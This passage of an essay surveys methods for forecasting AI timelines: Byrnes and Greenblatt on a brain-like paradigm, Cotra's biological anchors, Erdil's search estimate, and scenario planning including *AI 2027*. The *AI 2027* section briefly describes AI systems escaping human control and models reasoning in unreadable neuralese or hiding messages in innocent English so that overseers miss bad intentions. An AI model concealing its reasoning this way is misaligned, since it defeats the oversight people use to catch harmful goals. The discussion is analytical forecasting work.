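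Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes sees it as one general learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building it have to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which must also describe the rest of the body. Yet this design has produced farming, science and space rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Nobody understands how the cortex does this. Byrnes expects that once someone does, an AI will be able to teach itself new skills as people do, without engineers preparing training data for each one.

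Byrnes also guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, the leading LLM of 2022. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²², which a single gaming graphics card could eventually supply. The estimate depends on his views about what the brain computes, and using the brain as a yardstick is contentious. Yudkowsky, for example, has objected that machines may use computation in very different ways.

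Byrnes expects that getting from the first clearly impressive results to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. He defines superintelligence as AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He says the *AI 2027* scenario puts the same gap at millions of person-years. In calendar time, he expects the gap to last two years at most, and possibly no time at all if a single training run passes both points.

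Byrnes thinks the gap is small because most of the difficulty comes earlier. LLMs became impressive quickly by imitating human writing, but this also limits them, since it is unclear how imitation could take them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding by itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Until it could reach human level, such a system would be worse than existing LLMs and few people would pay attention to it. After that, a little more work and training should take it well beyond human level.

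### How fast would a new paradigm mature?

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, challenged this in the comments under the essay. He argues that weaker versions of any new paradigm will come first, and that developers will combine them with LLMs and run them on huge computers. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a far larger computer will train a system that automates much of AI research. He does not insist that LLMs will reach superintelligence.

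Simple core ideas do not guarantee quick progress. Greenblatt thinks one could explain the essentials of modern LLMs in about 30 pages, but getting from those ideas to today's models took years of research.

He then used Go, the board game, to estimate how far a system has to travel from skilled to superhuman. Measured against the spread of ability among human players, he puts a skilled player at 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5, which is 3 beyond the best human. AlphaZero gained perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. If g is that gain, the increase needed to cover the 5.5 standard deviations in between is

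10^(5.5/g)

This gives about 24 times the computation when g is 4 and about 560 times when g is 2. Greenblatt's own rounded range is 30 to 300 times.

The figure for g comes partly from AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best, a gain of 1.9 standard deviations for a little under three times the computation. Greenblatt warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computation when AI systems are matching top experts in general. At that rate, the last three standard deviations alone would take about 300 times as much computation.

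How long this would take depends on how much computation the new paradigm's first good version needs. If it already fills the largest data centres, a 30- to 300-fold increase would take one and a half to two and a half years at the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate. If it runs on one graphics card, 300 times as much computation is 300 cards, which many companies could get in an afternoon. The Go figures therefore support Greenblatt only if the early versions are inefficient, as he expects. He suggests that they might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain to match top experts, in which case improving their efficiency would be the slow part.

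Byrnes read Go differently, comparing LLMs to the older Go programs, which played fairly well, and the next paradigm to AlphaGo, which overtook them. Greenblatt replied that this analogy supports his own view, because it would mean that LLMs first automate a large share of human work, and the new paradigm then takes a year or two and vast computing resources to pass the best humans.

They also disagree about mixing the new paradigm with LLMs. Greenblatt sees no reason why developers could not train a brain-like system on a lot of human text, which would make it useful earlier and its progress more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with understanding. He argues that a thoughtful person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, and that she would probably understand less if a device in her head made her repeat it whenever the same situation arose. He agrees that people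 benefit from predicting what others will say, but thinks a system built to copy them would end up no better than an LLM.

Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps, the brain's algorithm must consist of many individually useful innovations and is unlikely to be all-or-nothing. Byrnes replied that a brain-like system could still fail to impress anyone until it was almost finished. He also doubted that engineers could add such parts to LLMs, if that was what the commenter meant, because he thinks the cortex does the essential work and LLM developers already know about the other parts worth copying. A third participant pointed out that someone copying a steam engine piece by piece might not have a working machine until they added the last piece, even though inventors had developed the engine through a series of cruder machines.

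Current research gives some support to the gradual view for LeCun's kind of replacement. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, treats an LLM as a special case of a world model, in which the "world" is a text and the only possible action is to add to it. Researchers are already working on intermediate steps between the two, such as models that predict several fragments of text at once or a summary of what comes later. The later steps could be much slower because they mean giving up the internet's ready supply of text and perhaps the transformer. This research doesn't rule out an unrelated discovery of the sort Byrnes has in mind.

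Byrnes's case rests on a learning algorithm that nobody has found, so there is no record on which to base the estimate of 30 person-years. Greenblatt has examples of AI systems passing through the range of human ability, although they come from board games. I think Byrnes has the heavier burden of proof, but his scenario deserves more than a negligible probability because the brain learns with so little data and power.

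In a side argument, Byrnes said that a simple idea could stay hidden for decades despite large rewards, and he gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which had a million-dollar prize and no proof. He expected LLMs to help find the next paradigm only in the way that programming tools do. In 2026 an LLM helped to solve the Riemann hypothesis, which makes it harder to assume that LLMs will play such a minor part in finding a new learning algorithm.

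### What each forecast expects to see

The two forecasts may be hard to tell apart for the next few years, because in both, LLMs become cheaper and more common but cannot run large projects alone. Disappointing progress in LLMs would not favour either forecast, and if LLMs replaced the best human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and Kokotajlo now expect, that would count against both.

In the stall forecast, by the end of 2027, people are openly discussing what should replace LLMs, according to Lunt's list. If LeCun's economic warning also comes true, investors lose a great deal of money. World models would then succeed in the industries AMI Labs hopes to serve, such as robotics, industrial control and healthcare, and outsiders could follow their progress product by product.

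Byrnes expects the important work on a new paradigm to attract little notice. It would consist of small demonstrations and research papers on learning algorithms, by people who need neither a data centre nor many customers. He thinks superintelligence would probably arrive before anyone had sold the new system widely. He estimates that the new paradigm will arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025, so several years without visible progress would be only weak evidence against his view.

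The clearest test would be a system that is not built on an LLM and does serious intellectual work that LLMs cannot do. If the stall forecast is right, that system would still need many years of engineering to reach human-level ability in all areas. Byrnes would instead expect superintelligence within two years of its arrival.

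## Estimating from what a task requires, whatever the design

Byrnes used the brain to argue for a particular kind of AI that nobody has built, but forecasters can also reason from it without assuming a design. A human brain does intellectual work with a limited amount of computation and experience, so some system with roughly those resources can do the same work. If a forecaster can estimate what such a system would need and when developers could afford it, the forecast date might not depend on whether the system is an LLM.

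The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in 1988. He estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, but by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used the same method and arrived at the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project recounts these forecasts in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and considers the method's record surprisingly good. Kurzweil and Legg may well be right, but the method has produced dates ranging from about 2010 to 2040.

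### Cotra's six anchors

The early forecasters mostly estimated the computation needed to run a brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI of comparable ability with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford it. The report concerns "transformative AI" (TAI), which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

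Nobody knows which biological process corresponds to training, so Cotra used six "anchors". The simplest, the lifetime anchor, counts the operations a brain performs before it reaches its peak. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 10²⁴. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need far more data than people do. GPT-3, the leading LLM of 2020, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. She then reduced the probability of the lowest values, because companies could already afford training runs of that size and had not produced TAI. This raised the median to 10²⁸.

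The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons appeared, some 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment, each with a nervous system about as simple as a nematode worm's, which performs perhaps 10⁴ operations a second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ operations.

Three "neural network" anchors lie between these extremes, and Cotra gave them the most weight. For these, the training computation is

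C = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs for each second of experience, which Cotra put at about 10¹⁶, ten times the figure for the brain. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The rest of the formula, K × P^α, is the number of these rounds of experience the model needs, which grows with its number of weights, P. Cotra's central value for P was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of connections in a human brain, and α was about 0.8.

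H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word can get feedback immediately, while a model learning to run a business might have to wait a year. Her medium-horizon anchor has a median H of about nine hours and a median C of 3 × 10³⁴, which implies about 10¹⁴ rounds of experience. The median C is 10³¹ if H is half a minute and 10³⁸ if H is a year.

The genome anchor uses the same formula and a long horizon, but sets P to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that describe brains, a much smaller search than one among all possible brains.

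| Anchor | Median training computation, in operations | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements. In the last case, she assumed that TAI would not arrive this century.

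### From a requirement to a date

To estimate when developers could afford these amounts, Cotra extended three trends. According to a summary by Epoch AI, she assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Together, these rates would multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year.

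The chance of TAI by a given year is then the share of the weighted distribution that falls within the amount of compute developers can afford by that year. Cotra estimated a chance of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

Although this calculation starts from biology, it still depends heavily on existing designs. Cotra stated all the requirements in terms of 2020 methods. For the neural network anchors, she took the ratio of computation to weights from the networks of the time, including transformers, and based α on how their need for data grew with size. The lifetime and evolution anchors do not specify a model size, but she still adjusted the lifetime figure for how inefficiently 2020 systems learned.

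In Cotra's model, algorithmic progress reduces the requirements at a steady rate after 2020, so a new design can affect the calculation only by contributing to that rate. Cotra recognised that a breakthrough could suddenly make an infeasible training run feasible, but a steady rate cannot show when this would happen. According to Epoch AI, she expected the model to underestimate the probability of TAI at distant dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

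### Faster growth than expected

In 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using figures from a 2025 report card in which John Crox checked a later version of the model against Epoch's data. Alexander says that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra was close on spending and prices, although she ignored the trend towards longer training runs. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 1.3-fold a year when the measured rate was 3.0-fold.

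GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, and Alexander estimates that AGI would take twelve orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, closing that gap takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (product of Cotra's inputs) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for Cotra) | 22 | 2042 |
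| 5.8-fold (Cotra's inputs with only algorithmic progress corrected) | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 12 | 2032 |

I suspect Alexander's 3.6 is a slip, because it is also his figure for the measured growth in computation before counting better algorithms, and it gives a date about ten years earlier than Cotra's median. The 2.5-fold rate gives a date much closer to her median, even though this simple calculation leaves out the faster spending growth she expected before 2025 and the later limits. If 2.5 is right, her growth forecast was even further off than Alexander reports, though algorithmic progress still accounts for more than half of the error on a logarithmic scale.

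Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers could work directly on improving an image benchmark but had no such test for TAI. The measured rate, a factor of 3.0 a year, corresponds to halving every seven or eight months, so even the unadjusted 16 months would have been far too slow. Alexander's explanation is that progress is slower on an easy task, where researchers have already found the best improvements, than at the frontier.

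Some critics noticed the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected mainly that Cotra's conclusion followed from assuming that computation would keep getting cheaper, but also pointed out that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important growth rates. Using a range of values for each would have given more weight to early dates. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as what Alexander considers the current median.

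Another criticism concerns the year to which Cotra's requirement applies. Cotra estimated how much less efficient machine learning was than the brain partly by comparing other inventions with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander quotes a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who points out that most of these comparisons would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. If so, it is unclear why the requirement should apply to 2020 in particular. Twenty years of algorithmic progress would reduce it about 190-fold at Cotra's rate and about 3.5 billion-fold at the measured rate, so an error in dating the requirement could matter as much as the choice of anchor.

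### Davidson's revision and the anchors today

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's method in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had commissioned her report. He divided AI research into many tasks and modelled how AI would speed up progress as it took over more of them. According to Alexander, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Davidson still assumed that existing algorithms would be good enough for AGI if developers had enough computation.

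Crox's report card brought Davidson's date for full automation of the economy forward from 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth in computation and algorithms moved it only to late 2034. The rest came from Crox's estimate that the best systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a share that is much harder to measure than that growth. The AI Futures Project no longer uses the brain to set the requirement, arguing in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that benchmark trends now provide better evidence.

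If effective compute has kept growing at the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the leading systems at the end of 2026 have used the equivalent of about 5 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods. This is more than the lifetime anchor and about a twentieth of the short-horizon anchor. At the same rate, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor in early 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor in 2031. If AI replaces the best human researchers in 2027, the date Lifland and Kokotajlo gave in their November 2026 update, Cotra will probably have overestimated the compute required as well as underestimating its growth.

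Alexander thinks METR's results have already ruled out the shortest horizons, because AI systems are still not AGI even though they can do most tasks that take people seconds. But METR's horizons describe finished models, while Cotra's horizon length describes the feedback a model needs during training. Cotra thought skills learned over short horizons might carry over to long tasks. Pretraining seems to work partly this way, although developers now also train LLMs on longer pieces of work.

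### Erdil's missing algorithm

Erdil also starts from the brain but treats the learning algorithm as the main unknown. He argues that a neural network should be able to do any cognitive task a person can do if it has 10¹⁵ operations a second to run on, 10²⁴ operations of training, as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. For most tasks, developers could supply everything except the algorithm by March 2025. Unlike Cotra, Erdil does not need to know how a future system's data requirements grow with its size.

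He then asks how much computation developers will have to use before they find a good enough algorithm. Evolution found the brain's algorithm, and Erdil estimates that this search used at most 10⁴⁵ operations, based on how much useful computation thermodynamics would have allowed. He estimates that developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total by 2025. He has no good way of narrowing the range between that total and the upper limit, so he uses a log-uniform prior, which gives the same probability to every order of magnitude in it.

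Suppose developers have used 10^a operations, the upper limit is 10^b, and the total grows by g orders of magnitude. The chance that they find the algorithm during this growth is

p = g / (b − a)

Erdil expected the total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, so g is 3. If a is 30, the chance is 3/15, or 20%. He halved this to 10% in case the whole model is wrong. The table shows the chance before halving, for different assumptions about the two ends of the range.

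| Upper limit on the search | 10²⁶ operations used so far | 10³⁰ operations used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ | 33% | 60% |
| 10⁴¹ (Cotra's evolution anchor) | 20% | 27% |
| 10⁴⁵ (Erdil's limit) | 16% | 20% |
| 10⁵⁰ | 13% | 15% |

The estimated chance is fairly stable as long as the upper limit is close to what evolution could have used. Raising Erdil's limit 100,000-fold lowers the chance only from 20% to 15%. The chance rises a lot if people can search far more efficiently than evolution did, and there are reasons to think they can. Cotra points out that natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test of intelligence. Researchers can also learn from their failures, while mutations are random.

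The assumption of equal probabilities is harder to defend than either limit. It makes the estimate depend on how much computation developers have used but not on how well their systems work. A developer who had used 10³⁰ operations and had only a clumsy chatbot would get the same 20% as one whose system could almost replace a researcher. Ignoring performance keeps the estimate from depending too much on LLMs, as Erdil intended, but by late 2026 it leaves out a lot of relevant evidence.

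Erdil thought the true chance was significantly above 10%, because developers do not have to match the brain's algorithm. They can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation, and spread the cost of training over many copies of the finished system. He expected the first human-level systems to be built this way, but did not estimate how much this raised the chance.

His approach also gives a rough order in which AI will master different tasks. It draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier to automate than seeing and moving, abilities that evolution has had much longer to refine in animals. Erdil therefore expected AI to do well at scientific reasoning before it matched people at physical skills. The recent proofs in mathematics fit this prediction, and so does the slow progress in robotics that LeCun cites against LLMs.

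### A different route, or a latest date?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, written largely as imaginary conversations with forecasters from Moravec onwards. He agreed that the brain shows AGI is possible, so people can predict that it will arrive eventually. But he thought people can almost never predict when a new invention will arrive until it is about two years away, and often not even then.

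The essay argues that the brain's use of computation reveals very little about when AGI will arrive, because AI researchers will build it by a different method that uses computation differently. It also argues, separately, that Cotra's dates were too late. Yudkowsky expected new paradigms to provide a cheaper way to build AGI long before anyone could afford the enormous training runs in her report. Alexander compares this to the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could by 1920.

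Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made (*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*). He had already conceded in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that TAI would almost certainly not come from one gigantic run of trial and error. He expected narrower systems to spread through the economy and gradually become more general, with better designs as well as more computation.

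Karnofsky still found the cost of brute force useful for judging how late TAI could reasonably be. If developers could afford even the very large training runs by 2060, they would also have had 40 years to look for something cheaper, and he would be mildly surprised if nothing had worked. He acknowledged that this was not a strict limit, since plentiful computation would not help if nobody could provide suitable training data or if some tasks could not be learned by trial and error. He put the chance of TAI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

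So far, the evidence supports Yudkowsky's view of the date more than his reason for it. If current forecasts are even roughly right, Cotra's median was decades too late. But progress has come mainly from more computation and better algorithms for the same family of models, as Cotra assumed. The long chains of thought of 2024 changed the paradigm modestly, but Alexander does not think they were the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a more careful version of the argument, in which either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected, which now looks more likely, or its slow progress would lead people to find something else.

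Yudkowsky's claim that we can learn very little from the brain is harder to judge. Correcting the growth rates in Cotra's calculation gives a date in the early 2030s, which would have been a valuable forecast in 2020. This might be partly luck, since the anchors span 13 orders of magnitude and the date depends on how she weighted them.

Karnofsky's upper bound has held so far, but it has barely been tested, because only a long delay could count against it. His limits on how early TAI might come have held up less well. He wrote that he would have little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of TAI by 2036 above 50%, but many forecasters now do. He had mentioned that investment and better AI could reinforce each other and make TAI come sooner, but Cotra's calculation did not include that effect.

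## Scenarios in place of a single trend line

In Cotra's calculation, a new design could only add to a steady rate of progress. A scenario writer can describe the design, give it a date and work out what would follow. Some writers produce several contrasting futures and decline to say how likely each is, while others write the single story they find most plausible.

### From nuclear war to oil

The method is usually traced to Herman Kahn at RAND, according to SRI's *Scenario planning*. Kahn joined in 1947, when RAND was the research arm of the US Air Force. Farsight's *The eccentric world of Herman Kahn* explains that RAND valued theory over experience because nobody had fought the kind of war the planners expected. In 1961 Kahn founded the Hudson Institute, which became known for using scenarios to forecast long-term trends.

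Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, tried Kahn's approach at Shell's French branch. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls that two large unknowns were how much natural gas would be available and whether France would open up its oil market. Two possible answers to each question gave four futures.

Planners still work in much the same way. They list the forces, or "drivers", that could change their situation, choose the most important and uncertain ones, combine their possible values, and write out how each combination could come about. They then look for signposts, which are events that would show early on which future is arriving.

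In the early 1970s, Wack's team gave Shell's top managers four worldwide scenarios that combined the obvious uncertainties, but the managers could not use them to make decisions. The team then tried to separate what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen. Wack's example of the latter is that heavy rain on the upper Ganges will flood the towns downstream within days. Similarly, the team calculated that Iran's oil reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, so Iran would stop trying to sell more oil and try to raise the price instead.

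Wack says this work prepared Shell for the oil crisis of 1973, though not for its timing. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, describes how later management writers turned the episode into a myth. It argues that Shell also used scenarios to persuade governments and the public that oil had a good future. Others had seen trouble coming too, and in 1972 President Nixon acknowledged that a fuel shortage was ahead.

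The most settled part of AI's near future is probably the data centres that companies are already paying for. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), cites a projection that five US companies would spend 736 billion dollars on capital investment in 2025 and 2026. Much of the computing power in these data centres will exist whichever AI design makes the best use of it.

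### Which futures the sets include

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, ranging from a plateau to a rapid take-off. According to the Centre's account of the method, the team started with 25 drivers and kept nine, treating each as something that either happens or does not. The nine include whether AI agents become economically useful, whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, and whether the major powers sign a binding safety agreement.

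Nine yes-or-no drivers give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories, which it later reworked. It dropped futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered them less useful to policymakers, not because it considered them unlikely. Readers therefore cannot estimate the chance of an outcome by counting the scenarios that contain it.

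None of the 25 drivers is a new design. The closest is whether developers get past the "data wall", a shortage of good training text, and the team left that out of the final nine. Most of the nine describe what AI can do or how governments respond, and a new design could bring about the same events, so the omission matters less than it might seem. But one driver depends on current methods, because the team counts a freely available model as powerful only if its training took more than 10²⁷ operations. The brain-like system that Byrnes imagines would need about 50,000 times fewer operations, so it could be superhuman and still not count as powerful.

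Hobbs and colleagues include new designs among their drivers of AI progress. They give four scenarios for 2030, based on information up to October 2025, and illustrate each by changing METR's trend in a different way. The task lengths in the table are for software work at a 50% success rate.

| Scenario | New methods | Doubling time of task length | Task length in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
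|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Nothing on the scale of the transformer | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | Gradual improvements | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Breakthroughs, or extensions of current methods | Unchanged | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Breakthroughs, and AI helping with research | Each doubling is 10% faster | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

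The days in the table seem to be 24 hours long. Eight doublings from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes make about 585 hours, which is 24 full days but more than three months of full-time work.

Small changes in the doubling time have very large effects. At seven months each, eight doublings take 56 months. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, fewer than five fit into the same period. If each takes 10% less time, about 15 fit, and the task length grows roughly 40,000-fold. Continuing the last rule would make the task length infinite after 70 months, because

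7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70

The lowest scenario, in which progress stalls, was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. In early 2026, even the low end of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was above that scenario's figure. Progress could still stall at a higher level.

Hobbs and colleagues offer several explanations for each outcome, and new designs are only one of them. Progress could continue because larger models keep improving or because somebody makes a breakthrough, and it could stall because ideas or investment run out. None of the four scenarios has LLMs stalling and something else replacing them, which is the future that Ruthenis and Byrnes both expect. A government could prepare for all four and still have no plan for a few years of slow progress followed by a sudden jump.

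### Stories written forwards

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote the most plausible account he could of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that account were true, and continued this way to 2026. He pointed out that the ending then follows from the earlier years, whereas most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it.

In the story, companies first train ever larger transformers on images as well as text and turn them into chatbots. By 2025, size no longer matters most. Developers instead let models run for longer, writing notes to themselves, and combine them into "bureaucracies" whose parts each have their own job. In the story, developers also merge language models with the game-playing AIs of the 2010s. They make a transformer one component of a larger system, which they train by reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, a board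 game of negotiation and betrayal. The same technique then produces useful AI assistants in 2026.

Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be for existing technology. He had foreseen that language models would be combined with reinforcement learning, and what would result, but he judged that this had not happened in the way he had described. Developers trained the models on mathematics, code and web research, and made little use of games.

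Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a larger scale in *AI 2027*. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended trends in computation, algorithms and benchmark scores. They thought these trends would no longer be a reliable guide after that, because in their scenario AI greatly speeds up AI research.

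The story follows an invented American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than without AI. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the rate, and the next month Chinese spies steal it. In March Agent-3 is better than any human programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as without AI, because experiments still take time and extra programming helps less and less.

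In one scenario, AI surpasses people at every task by the end of 2027. The story then has two endings. In one, companies and governments keep racing and lose control of their AI, and in the other they slow down and things go better.

### A design change with a date

Two of the changes behind these models concern learning and memory. Developers train Agent-2 continuously, updating its weights every day with new data. Agent-3 stores its long-term memory as lists of numbers, while earlier agents kept notes in text.

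The most important change to the design is called "neuralese", reasoning that the model does not express in words. It would fix the weakness that Lunt considers fundamental. At present, an LLM can send a result back to its first layer only by writing a fragment of text and reading it again. Choosing one fragment out of 100,000 conveys log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits of information. The model's internal state at that point consists of several thousand numbers, and feeding them straight back to the early layers could convey over 1,000 times as much information.

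Researchers at Meta had already published a version of neuralese in 2024. As far as the authors knew, no leading company had used it in its best models. They attributed this to the way transformers are trained. During pretraining, the whole text is known in advance, so a transformer can practise predicting every word at once. With neuralese, it would have to wait for the result of each step before starting the next, losing much of its advantage over recurrent networks.

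*AI 2027* forecasts that this trade-off will look much better by April 2027, because techniques will improve and more of the training will come after pretraining. If that forecast is wrong, models might instead reason in an artificial language that people can't read, or learn to hide messages in harmless-looking English. In either case, the story would continue much as before. If the models still reasoned in mostly honest English, people would notice bad intentions more easily and the outlook would be better. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander, who helped write the scenario, treats the way AIs communicate as pivotal.

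A scenario gives readers more to check than a trend line does. METR's curve would look the same whether models reasoned in text or in neuralese, but the scenario's forecast and Lunt's prediction that LLMs will still be using text at the end of 2027 can't both be right. Readers can also check the scenario's reasoning before then. The later stages of training have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, so one of the conditions for neuralese has largely been met. If companies still don't adopt it, the scenario was probably wrong about what was holding it back.

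The method works only for designs that somebody can already describe. *AI 2027* handles other designs as a trend line does, by counting paradigm shifts as part of the overall rate of algorithmic progress. When Agent-3 quadruples that rate, the increase includes discoveries that the authors could not name.

### Why detailed stories seem more likely than they are

A story becomes less likely with every detail its author adds, because the probability that A and B both happen is

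P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and this can never be greater than P(A). If a scenario has 20 steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a chance of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. People often feel the opposite, because each detail helps to explain the next.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Of these students, 85% thought "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" was more probable than "Linda is a bank teller."

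Another of their experiments involved 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average (geometric mean) estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. Adding an event more than tripled the estimate, although it cannot raise the true probability.

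Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, described a related problem with sets of scenarios in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to judge the probabilities of several possible futures for a country, such as Canada holding together or breaking up. Exactly one of these futures had to happen, so their probabilities should have added up to one. After the experts broke the futures down into more detailed scenarios and judged each of those, the total exceeded one. The effect was greater among the experts who drew on many different ideas, the group that usually forecast better, than among those who relied on one big theory. Open-minded people seem to find it easier to imagine how each scenario could come true.

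The same thing could easily happen to someone reading the OECD's scenarios. Suppose a reader considers them one at a time and gives them probabilities of 20%, 40%, 40% and 30%, which total 130%. Dividing each figure by 1.3 brings the total to 100%, with probabilities of about 15%, 31%, 31% and 23%. However, this correction assumes that the reader overestimated every probability by the same proportion and that no other future is possible.

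### What scenarios are for

Many scenario planners would accept these results but say they were not estimating probabilities. Harvard Business Review makes this point about Shell, and Hobbs and colleagues and the Centre for Future Generations chose not to give probabilities. In 2026, the British government published GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* as a way to test policies and stated that the scenarios were not predictions.

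Planners can test a plan against a fairly unlikely future. A company that intends to supervise its AI by reading the chain of thought can ask what it would do if the next model reasoned in neuralese. It only needs to know that this is plausible enough to be worth preparing for. Leaving out probabilities does not remove the bias, though, because a government with a limited budget still has to decide which future to prepare for first, and it may favour the most vivid one.

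Writers also use scenarios to find possibilities they had overlooked. Kokotajlo told Collier that he only thought to ask how chatbots would come to see themselves and their place in the world when he reached that point in the story. The Istanbul experiment is consistent with this benefit. The contradiction between the two groups' estimates does not by itself show which was wrong, and the analysts who saw only the suspension of relations may have put the probability too low because they did not think of an invasion.

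This defence is less convincing for *AI 2027*, which states that its goal is predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and recommends writing stories in addition to ordinary forecasts. His standard for *What 2026 looks like* was that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible. A story can meet that standard and still have a tiny chance of coming true in full.

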